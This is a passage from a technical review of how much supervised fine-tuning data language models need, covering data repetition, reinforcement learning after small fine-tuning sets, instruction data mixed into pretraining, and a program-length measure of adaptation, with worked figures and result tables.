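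Model size seems to matter too. After training on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, the project's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on AIME, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained by Ye and colleagues scored 50.2%. Different teams ran the two tests, but a gap of 20.9 percentage points is wide.

The power laws for school mathematics support the same conclusion. On the fitted curves, Llama-3 8B reaches 35.5% with 100 examples, while Llama-2 7B reaches only 21.5% with all 7,500. Switching the base model therefore helped more than a 75-fold increase in data. Llama-3 70B reaches about 86% with the full set. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the models' curves never cross, so the best model before fine-tuning is still the best afterwards.

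Some examples also have no effect because the base model lacks the background knowledge to learn from them. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them after the training loss had levelled off. Across ten datasets, the models consistently failed on an average of 15.3% of the examples. The team identifies five causes, including missing background knowledge and examples that contradict each other or what the model learned in pretraining.

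### Repeating a small set

The experiments so far usually varied the number of examples and the amount of training together. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace). They fixed training at 51,200 weight updates with one example per update, so a model could train on 51,200 different examples once or on 3,200 examples 16 times each. They used the base versions of Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, along with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and drew the examples from Olmo 3's reasoning data.

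| Distinct examples × epochs | Olmo3-7B: AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 / GPQA | Qwen3-8B: AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 / GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.7% / 22.3% / 11.5% | 12.3% / 11.2% / 21.6% |
| 12,800 × 4 | 33.3% / 29.2% / 20.2% | 20.6% / 20.0% / 35.6% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 42.3% / 39.2% / 34.0% | 30.6% / 31.2% / 51.0% |

Models trained on fewer examples with more repetition did much better on every test. The team had chosen the learning rate to suit a single pass over 51,200 examples, so the set-up, if anything, favoured the larger dataset. Olmo3-7B averaged 38.4% across the three tests after training on only 400 examples repeated 128 times, against 17.2% after the single pass.

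The benefit has a limit that varies by model. Olmo3-7B levelled off after about 16 epochs. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs with an average of 37.6% and fell to 30.4% at 128. Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 with 29.1% and fell to 12.4%. The gains stopped roughly when a model could predict nearly every token of its training responses. By then the loss on held-out examples had risen substantially, the usual sign of overfitting, as in InstructGPT's supervised stage. Kopiczko and colleagues offer no definite explanation and call the effect an open problem.

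Much of the gain on GPQA came from learning to stop and give an answer, which is closer to format than to skill. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of 11.5% suggests a problem other than bad reasoning. After the single pass, Olmo3-7B completed only 31% of its GPQA answers within the 30,000-token limit, and 43% of the completed answers were correct. After 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, it completed 99%, and 41% of those were correct. The single-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions, which could hide some improvement in reasoning.

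Whether the traces reached correct answers mattered less than one might expect. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on traces from Qwen3-8B that ended in wrong answers. The model did about as well as when trained on correct traces, and somewhat better on GPQA. The researchers suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 data were correct, and Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from any method of filtering out bad answers. If a model mainly learns from the examples how to reason at length, wrong answers would do little harm.

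These results show that the number of examples is a poor measure of volume for reasoning data. With the same number of updates, the model trained on a sixteenth of the examples scored about twice as high. The number of updates isn't enough either, since it is the same in every row of the table while the scores differ. A useful description of volume has to give both the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them.

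The results don't contradict the power laws, because Raghavendra and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so the number of updates grew with the number of examples. Under those conditions, Kopiczko and colleagues also found that more examples helped when the traces came from a capable teacher. Going from 400 to 1,600 examples over 16 epochs raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5% with traces from Qwen3-8B, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

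### Fine-tuning for form, reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without more worked solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai tested how much fine-tuning a model needs before reinforcement learning. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion weights, and the same school mathematics problems as Raghavendra and colleagues.

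Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times, eight in this case. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that can't format its answers in a way the grader accepts will rarely earn a reward, even if its arithmetic is right.

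A little fine-tuning can fix that. The team wrote "form-only" examples, each with a trivial sum, one line of reasoning and an answer in the required layout. In one version the sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Accuracy below is the share of problems for which at least one of two attempts was correct.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
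| Full set of correct worked solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 form-only examples with correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 form-only examples with wrong sums | 69.30% |

Eight examples with incorrect arithmetic can't have taught the model mathematics. At the team's settings, they amount to eight weight updates. Reinforcement learning then ran for 40,000 steps on the full set of problems, so the model needed extensive training even though it needed very few demonstrations.

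Before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on correct worked solutions reached 43.61% accuracy, while models fine-tuned on solutions with errors inserted by the team averaged 13.80%. After reinforcement learning, both reached about 60%. Across all 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency, accuracy before reinforcement learning barely predicted accuracy after it. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns form from fine-tuning and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. They suspect that thorough training on worked solutions makes a model rely on one way of solving problems and explore less.

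The eight-point gap between wrong and correct sums has no obvious explanation and may be chance, which is a reason for caution about other differences of that size. But form-only examples outperformed the full set at nearly every size from 8 to 256. The evidence comes from one small model and one fairly easy set of problems. Some of the improvement over no fine-tuning may also come from the model solving problems more consistently rather than becoming able to solve new ones. With 32 attempts per problem, the model without fine-tuning solved 80.1%, and the fine-tuned models were less than ten points ahead.

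Raghavendra reaches a compatible view in a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the style of step-by-step reasoning. More examples help, but they are expensive for the improvement they bring. Reinforcement learning is more efficient when it starts from a fine-tuned model, because the reward can then improve accuracy instead of style.

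### Dataset sizes in current recipes

Developers of open models use far more than a thousand examples. Olmo 2, released in 2024, used 939,000 for supervised fine-tuning, then 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). The Instruct version of Olmo 3 used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

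Token counts have grown even more, partly because reasoning traces are long. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* lists 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the Olmo 3 family and about 6.1 trillion tokens for the earlier stages, a ratio of 1 to 135. For SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model, it lists 37.5 billion and 11.2 trillion, a ratio of 1 to 300. The ratio for the LIMA set was 1 to 1.9 million.

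The developers made these datasets large mainly to cover a wide range of skills. The Olmo 3 team collected prompts "across a diverse set of skills" from other open projects, filtered them and generated new reasoning traces. The Instruct data include about 302,000 chat examples, 228,000 on using software tools and 186,000 on Python algorithms. SmolLM3's developers also combined many datasets, including questions generated from school mathematics problems and instructions where a program can check whether the response complies.

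A large dataset doesn't prove that a model needs that much data, since examples are fairly cheap to generate. Kopiczko and colleagues took examples from Olmo 3's reasoning data and found that they worked better in small, repeated sets. But they never compared those sets with the full Olmo 3 recipe, which uses over two million examples and runs for two epochs.

*Olmo 3* lists about 753,000 mathematics examples from a single source in its reasoning data, many of them different solutions to the same problem. The same data includes only 290 examples to teach the model who it is.

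## Instruction data mixed into pretraining (2024–2026)

In the experiments described above, the instruction examples came last in training, so their effect could come from their content or their position. Developers and researchers have since put instruction data into pretraining as well, which partly separates the two explanations.

### Mixed in or trained last

Suppose instruction data makes up a share s of the tokens in a shuffled training run. On average, each update then changes the weights w by about

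Δw = −η · [(1 − s) · g₁ + s · g₂],

where η is the learning rate, g₁ is the gradient of the loss on general text and g₂ is the gradient on instruction data. (A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way.) If s is small and the gradients conflict, general text decides the direction. Training on the examples alone sets s to 1. Every update then points towards the examples, and the model no longer rehearses general text.

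A toy calculation gives an idea of the difference. Let r be the rate at which a model follows a question with an answer, and let each update move r one hundredth of the way towards the rate in the current batch. Take a rate of 10% in general text and 100% in the tuning set, with 350,000 updates on the first and 470 on the second, as for LLaMA and LIMA. With all the data shuffled together, r averages about 10.1%. With the 470 updates at the end, it finishes at

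1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁷⁰ ≈ 99.2%.

Another 470 updates on general text would take it back to 10.8%.

The step of one hundredth is invented. A real model can also keep different habits in different contexts, for instance after a chat marker, so mixing may dilute the examples less than this. The value r describes a simple habit. A skill such as programming takes many different examples to learn, so the amount of data may matter more than its order.

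Many developers now use mid-training, which falls between these extremes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on a smaller, better mixture of data while the learning rate falls. The mixture still includes general text, but instruction data has a larger share than before, and little training follows to undo its effect. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so its team concentrated on removing test questions from this stage.

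### Instruction pairs throughout pretraining

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) mixed instruction data into pretraining from the start. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to read a passage and write tasks about it, with answers. The model produced 200 million task-answer pairs from a fifth of their web texts. These pairs made up about 10 billion of the run's 100 billion tokens. They placed each set of pairs after its passage and computed the loss on every token.

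The team trained models with 500 million and 1.3 billion weights and compared each with a model trained on the same number of tokens of raw text. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the smaller model scored 46.6, against 45.1 for its raw-text counterpart, and the larger one scored 49.7 against 48.6. Gains of 1.5 and 1.1 points are small for 10 billion tokens of instruction data.

The instruction data helped more during later tuning. On MMLU, both versions of the smaller model started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the team instruction-tuned them on FLAN, the version pretrained with instruction data soon pulled ahead and kept improving. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it learned faster because the tasks in the two stages were similar. Some of the advantage may also come from Mistral-7B, which is at least five times as large as the models trained on its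 output.

They also continued the pretraining of Llama3-8B on biomedical abstracts and financial news, adding instruction-response pairs about each text and a collection of general instructions. The average score rose from 53.6 to 61.3 in biomedicine and from 70.1 to 74.7 in finance. Training on the general instructions alone raised the scores to 58.6 and 73.3. About two thirds of each gain therefore required no specialist content, which suggests that the model already knew much of the material but answered the test questions badly.

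### From no instruction data to nothing else

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, varied the share of instruction data in continued pretraining from 0% to 100%. They collected 130 million instruction examples in English and Japanese, or 92 to 95 billion tokens depending on the model's tokenizer. At each share, they trained four pretrained models with 1.2 to 1.8 billion parameters for another 25,000 updates, using raw text for the rest of the data. Each run used roughly 105 billion tokens for one model and 210 billion for the others, so the highest shares required repeating examples. They then fine-tuned every version on the same million examples.

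The main test was MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that GPT-4o graded out of 10. Scores rose with the share of instruction data, both before and after the final fine-tuning. The largest gain came between 0% and 20%, and scores levelled off between 80% and 100%.

The table compares versions trained on raw text alone in the extra stage with versions trained on equal parts of coding, general, mathematics and reasoning examples. Scores are from English tests after fine-tuning, and the brackets show how much fine-tuning changed them.

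| Test | Raw text only | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, coding | 2.82 (+135%) | 4.65 (+17%) |
| MT-Bench, mathematics | 2.25 (+104%) | 4.29 (+24%) |
| MT-Bench, reasoning | 3.39 (+161%) | 4.01 (+26%) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13% (+1,131%) | 29% (+8%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8% (+188%) | 37% (+1%) |

The same million examples more than doubled every score of the raw-text versions and changed the others' scores far less. The apparent effect of a tuning set therefore depends on how much similar data the model has already seen. Both versions were trained on these examples last, but the raw-text versions still scored well below the others, which suggests that the position of data in training isn't all that matters.

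The final fine-tuning had more updates than the earlier stage, about 31,000 against 25,000. However, its two passes covered only about 0.8 billion response tokens, and its peak learning rate was a fifteenth as high.

Two features of the set-up may exaggerate the gap. The instruction data included the GSM8K training problems, so the last row partly reflects training for that benchmark. The raw-text versions were trained for 25,000 updates at a learning rate typical of pretraining, which could have erased abilities some of the models already had. The experiment also doesn't test adding instruction data early, because all of it came after trillions of tokens of ordinary pretraining.

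More training on the same pool helped only a little. With 60% instruction data, one model's English score after fine-tuning rose from 5.18 with 25,000 updates to 5.34 with 100,000. A related model with 13 billion parameters scored 6.58 after 100,000 updates. Kodama and Oda take this as a sign that instruction data also benefits larger models, but they compared the 13-billion-parameter model with smaller models, not with one of the same size trained on raw text.

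### Languages and tasks

More Japanese examples improved Japanese scores in all four models. The effect on English depended on the original pretraining. In the three models that had probably trained on little Japanese, English scores improved somewhat when Japanese made up 20% to 60% of the examples, then fell as the share approached 100%. The fourth model had trained on roughly equal amounts of both languages, and its English scores did not noticeably fall.

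All four models scored slightly higher on the English MT-Bench after training on only Japanese examples than after training on only English ones, and an equal mixture worked best. Kodama and Oda attribute this to transfer between languages, but the kind of data may also have contributed. About a third of the English tokens came from FLAN's academic tasks, while much of the Japanese data was multi-turn conversation, which is closer to what MT-Bench tests. English reasoning was an exception, with every model scoring 0.5 to 1.0 points lower after Japanese-only training than after training on the equal mixture.

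Raising a task type's share of the examples from zero to half improved scores on the matching tests, but raising it to 100% generally brought no further gain. A mixture with half its tokens in reasoning did better than an equal four-way split in seven of eight comparisons, four of them statistically significant. Training on general tasks alone gave poor results, with a GSM8K score of 7% after fine-tuning.

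The final fine-tuning only partly made up for categories missing from the extra stage. Models that had seen no mathematics examples in that stage reached 24% on GSM8K, against 37% for models given the balanced mixture. Kodama and Oda say that fine-tuning improved missing categories by less than 10%, but their results include exceptions. For example, models with no reasoning examples improved by 25.5% on English reasoning, though they still scored below the balanced models. Among models with balanced data, fine-tuning improved mathematics and reasoning more than coding, where the earlier stage had largely determined performance.

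### Can fine-tuning catch up?

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether later fine-tuning can make up for leaving reasoning data out of pretraining. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general text, while for the others 200 billion of the tokens (20%) were reasoning data in question-and-answer form. This data came from the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples, from a much larger and more varied set with short answers, or from both.

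The team then fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million reasoning samples and, in a separate run, gave the general-text model twice as much fine-tuning. The last two columns use different tests, so they cannot be compared with each other.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Average before fine-tuning | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None | Doubled | 52.7 | 34.0 |
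| OpenThoughts | Standard | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large varied set | Standard | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | Standard | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The team's own comparison puts the first row at 26.6 after fine-tuning. Another of its tables gives 29.9 for the same model tuned on OpenThoughts, which is the data the other models had, so doubling seems to have added about four points and not seven.)

Akter and colleagues conclude that a model pretrained without reasoning data cannot catch up. The gap of 13 to 17 points behind the models with varied data supports this, but the doubled model came much closer to the OpenThoughts model. It was slightly ahead in science and 2.5 points behind in mathematics. Most of its deficit came from a single coding test, on which it scored 14.6% against the OpenThoughts model's 24.8%.

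The models also received different amounts of data. OpenThoughts answers average over 10,000 tokens, so the doubled fine-tuning used roughly 100 billion tokens, while the other models had 200 billion in pretraining and about 50 billion in fine-tuning. Doubling is therefore a weak test of whether fine-tuning could ever make up the difference.

After reinforcement learning, the model with both kinds of reasoning data averaged 56.7 and the general-text model averaged 37.9. Some of that gap probably reflects answer format. On MMLU, the general-text model fell from 61.7% before any fine-tuning to 41.1% after both later stages, while the other model rose from 65.4% to 72.9%. The testing methods differed, but the general-text model more likely failed to finish its answers or put them in the required form than lost a third of its knowledge.

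The best evidence that data's position in training matters comes from using the same data at different stages. The varied set was more useful than OpenThoughts in pretraining but worse for fine-tuning. Models with reasoning data in their pretraining averaged 31.5 after fine-tuning on the varied set and 45.0 after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. Doubling the varied data in fine-tuning left the average almost unchanged and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. The varied set's answers average about 550 tokens, so a model that trains on them last may stop reasoning at length, whatever it learned before. Instruction-following scores, however, were higher with the varied set (54.6) than with OpenThoughts (43.6).

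Some early data had no visible effect until later tuning, as in the MMLU result of Cheng and colleagues. Adding OpenThoughts to the varied set did not change the average score after pretraining, but raised it by four points after fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning used OpenThoughts again, the gain may come partly from repeating the same examples. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* gives a mathematical account of such delayed effects, in which diverse and balanced pretraining data builds hidden abilities that post-training activates.

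### What recent base models have already seen

If a base model was pretrained on instruction data, the thousand examples in a later experiment are only part of the instruction data it has seen. Outsiders often can't check whether it was. Kodama and Oda, for example, could not tell whether the pretraining of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 had included instruction data.

Researchers can count the instruction data in the pretraining of openly documented models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that specialised data near the end of pretraining improved many benchmark scores, and *OLMo-Detect* lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN, an instruction dataset, in the pool for that stage. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contains 100 billion tokens in total.

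| Material in Olmo 3's mid-training | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 billion |
| Code | 20.0 billion |
| Mathematics | 19.2 billion |
| Generated questions and answers | 13.9 billion |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 billion |
| Instruction collections | 6.1 billion |

The last row is mostly FLAN, at 5.0 billion tokens, and the rest is 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3. The developers included both to prime the model for instruction tuning. They also kept web text in the mixture so that it would not differ too much from the earlier data.

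They left out the chat markers and separated the messages with blank lines. A base model trained this way could answer badly in a chat format, as An and colleagues' models did, even though it had seen more than a million instruction examples.

Instruction data also influenced which web pages Olmo 3 was trained on. Its developers trained a classifier to score the quality of web text, with instruction and chat datasets among its good examples and ordinary web pages as its bad ones. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. Counting instruction tokens misses this effect because the pages are ordinary text.

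If someone tuned Olmo 3's base model on LIMA's 750,000 tokens, the model would already have seen about 8,000 times as much instruction data in mid-training. Its instruction collections there contain 6.1 billion tokens, not counting the reasoning traces or the generated questions. Including this earlier data makes the disproportion thousands of times smaller but does not remove it, because 6.1 billion tokens is only about a thousandth of the model's roughly 6 trillion, too small a share for the proportional prediction to work.

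The objection is strongest for recent results on reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues got large gains from 400 reasoning traces on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model, but its mid-training had already included 8.3 billion tokens of such traces, some from an earlier OpenThoughts collection. Their result therefore doesn't show how few traces a model without that preparation would need.

This objection applies much less to the early small-data results, because they predate the practice. Solaiman and Dennison's experiment dates from 2021, and the pretraining sources listed for LLaMA, LIMA's base model, include no instruction dataset. Hewitt and colleagues guarded against the objection by including OLMo-7B in their tests.

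These early results mostly concern format and conduct, so the reply gives less support to claims about skill. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, only one of them with instruction data, and then tune both on the same thousand examples. Kodama and Oda used a similar design, but with a million examples in the final stage and models with fewer than two billion weights.

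## Measuring adaptation in bits (2026)

Examples, tokens and updates measure how much data a model trains on, but a base model could already have predicted much of that data. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the information the model still needs. Their measure of adaptation is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that makes a given model reach a given score on a task.

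Measuring program length puts three kinds of evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis on one scale. LIMA adapted a model with few examples, LoRA does it by training few weights, and prompts such as URIAL do it without changing any weights. In each case, one can write a program that contains the examples, weights or prompt, and measure its length.

### The shortest program for a task

A task T has a set of possible inputs, a probability of meeting each one, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its expected result over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

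C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

To get 90% of the problems right, such a program would have to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program use the weights θ of a pretrained model without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. If the weights don't help with the task, the shortest program doesn't use them and the difference is zero.

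In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many complex tasks of practical interest become simple given a pretrained model. That is, C(T_δ) is high, but C(T_δ | θ) is at most b, where b is a relatively small number of bits and δ is a relatively high score. The team found no principled way to choose b and δ, so they plotted the best score they could reach at each program length.

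Only the second quantity can be measured, because nobody knows the shortest program that solves school mathematics without a model. The nearest evidence comes from a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights, for which the team's best program solved 1.1% of the problems.

The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it is uncomputable, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. But any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

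### How a training set becomes a program

A program that contains training examples can be short because the model itself compresses them. Text that the model already predicts well takes few bits to encode. Suppose a problem says that Tom has two apples and buys three more, and the answer is "Tom has 5 apples." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability at first | Bits | Probability after some training | Bits |
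|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| has | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| apples | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 6 |

The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the token's probability. At first, the whole sentence leaves an interval 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/1024 wide, which a binary number of about ten digits can identify. As ordinary text, at eight bits per character, the sentence takes 136 bits.

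To build the program, the researchers compress the first batch of examples with the original model and then train the model on that batch. They compress the second batch with the updated model, train on it, and repeat this for the remaining batches. When the program runs, it decodes the first batch, trains on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next. After the last batch, it has the same tuned model, which then answers the test questions.

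Later batches therefore tend to take fewer bits to encode than earlier ones. In the table, "Tom" takes fewer bits because the model has learned that an answer comes next, while "5" takes the same number because the model's arithmetic has not improved. The total number of bits is the training loss in base 2, and the team calculated file sizes from the loss to save time.

The largest training set, for school mathematics, has 395,000 examples and compresses to about 30 million bits with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. That is about 76 bits per example, or fewer than ten characters of ordinary text. Many of the examples are variations on the same 7,500 problems, which makes them easier to predict.

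### Prompts, examples and adapters

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways and compared their scores at each length.

| What the program contains | Length of its script | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt with a few examples, sometimes with a description of the task | 3,704 bits | Shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples and code to train on them | 2,832 bits | Medium lengths |
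| The trained weights of a LoRA adapter | 8,376 bits | Longest programs |

Prompts gave modest gains for very few bits. Training on subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples gave larger gains but took more bits. Adapters take many bits because each weight is normally stored in 16, although one variant also learned how precisely to store its weights. The baseline, which stores every weight of the tuned model, takes about 50 billion bits for SmolLM3.

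The length covers only the finished program and leaves out the work of finding it. An adapter may have been trained on the whole dataset, but the program includes only the resulting weights. For instruction following, the team had a fully trained reasoning model, Olmo3-32B-Think, write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept 37,000 correct ones, none of which counts towards an adapter's length. Excluding this work is reasonable when measuring how much information a model lacks, but it means a developer can't use the length to estimate how much data to collect.

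### What a few thousand bits achieved

The team tested SmolLM3, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Olmo 3 trains on billions of tokens of instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, which comes later, so the objection that the model had already seen such data largely doesn't apply to these results.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with a reference version.

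Most of those bits are code. The script that runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits. Even with the shorter of the two scripts for prompts and training examples, the 4,358-bit program has room for only 1,526 bits of content, or 191 bytes. The count also excludes all software libraries, including one that does the arithmetic coding. In theory, the choice of programming language and libraries changes every length by at most a constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits is large relative to programs this short.

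School mathematics can't fit into 191 bytes, so Olmo3-32B must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. But the jump to 72.2% doesn't measure how much its reasoning improved, because the team used minimal prompts and the low starting scores may be partly due to format.

An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows how large this effect can be. The developers trained two versions of a model on the same instruction data, one with special chat markers and one without. The version trained without the markers scored 49.43 on GSM8K. The version trained with them scored 0, mainly because it inserted the markers into its output and the grader could not extract the answers.

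The finished Olmo 3 base models also do much better in their developers' own tests, where the 32B model scores 80.6% and the 7B scores 75.5%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 78.4% and 67.6% by adapting the earlier versions. The two evaluations used different prompts, and the finished models had also been through mid-training, which included a lot of mathematics. Instruction data and reasoning traces contributed to that improvement. When the developers removed both from a trial mixture but kept its size the same, the average mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

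### The cost of the last few points

Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph. That program was 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one and scored 6.2 percentage points higher. Even the longest programs brought no substantial further gain.

Following instructions exactly took more information than one might expect from the earlier experiments on chat. The test, IFEval, adds rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. The team reports that all three models peaked at slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, though it puts the figure for Olmo3-7B at 25 million. An and colleagues' response-tuned models had also tended to miss exact requirements of this kind. (The random-weight version of Olmo3-7B managed 26.6% on IFEval after adaptation, presumably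 because even nonsense can avoid commas.)

SmolLM3 needed the longest program. Its mathematics score improved until the program reached 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, and then levelled off at 58.4%. At that length, the program stores every weight of the tuned model.

The true figure is probably far lower. A program containing the compressed training set could repeat the training and reach essentially the same weights, and the whole set takes up about 30 million bits, roughly 1,700 times less. The team tried programs with the full dataset, but at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for programs that stored all the weights. The difference in program size may therefore depend partly on which settings they tried.

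After post-training, the models needed much shorter programs. SmolLM3's best scores rose to 82.8% in mathematics and 70.5% on IFEval, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, it needed one about 500 times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

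But post-training puts the information into the weights, which the measure doesn't count. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had already been trained on these tasks. The team acknowledges that this could explain part of the effect, and repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference. The comparison also doesn't isolate post-training, because mid-training took place between the two versions as well. For SmolLM3, the stages in between used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as its post-training.

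### A reply to the saturation objection

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that skills keep improving as a power law with more examples. They assumed that a model with the knowledge and ability for a task should need only a few examples to reach its best score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs no such assumption. Their definition includes a target score because the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. A model that reaches 72% with a few hundred bytes and 78% with 150 kilobytes is easy to adapt to the first score and harder to adapt to the second.

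This makes the hypothesis compatible with the power laws but hard to refute, because almost any model that improves quickly at first will satisfy it if the target is low enough. Zhou and colleagues' original claim was stronger because it covered knowledge and capabilities in general. The new definition is more useful for comparing particular models and tasks than for testing that general claim.

The team also used its measure to reassess earlier work that had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the compressed mathematics dataset.

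### Superficial changes in the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, had defined "superficial" by where a change occurs in the network. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, using many layers that combine information from different words. A final matrix W then converts h into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues left the earlier layers of a base model fixed and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

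scores = (W + ΔW) · h.

The correction ΔW was trained to make the base model's probabilities match those of an aligned version, token by token. It can change which words the model prefers but not how the model processes the context, so whatever it achieves counts as superficial.

They tested Llama 2 and its official chat versions, and included models tuned on the LIMA examples for comparison.

| Model | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses |
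|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| 7B with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B tuned on LIMA | 11.4% | 51% | 82% |
| 13B with corrected output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The corrected output layer eliminated harmful responses. Across the two model sizes, it also achieved 58% of the chat versions' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness, which shows that the model wasn't simply refusing every request. The correction could only use information from the fixed layers, so those layers must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

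Training on LIMA's examples, by contrast, made both models respond harmfully more often than the base models did, probably because the examples taught them to answer requests and included only 13 refusals.

Chen and colleagues also examined the responses token by token. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens, and the correction removed nearly all of that difference, but it was less successful later on. In one problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and left out the quantities. The corrected model worked through the problem in order and got the right subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right answer, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is not entirely superficial, because reasoning and combining information from the context depend on the earlier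 layers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to treat knowledge as superficial only if a change to the last layer can bring it out. When they adapted only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. In Llama-2-7B, the output layer's matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each, a correction to it takes up about 2 billion bits.

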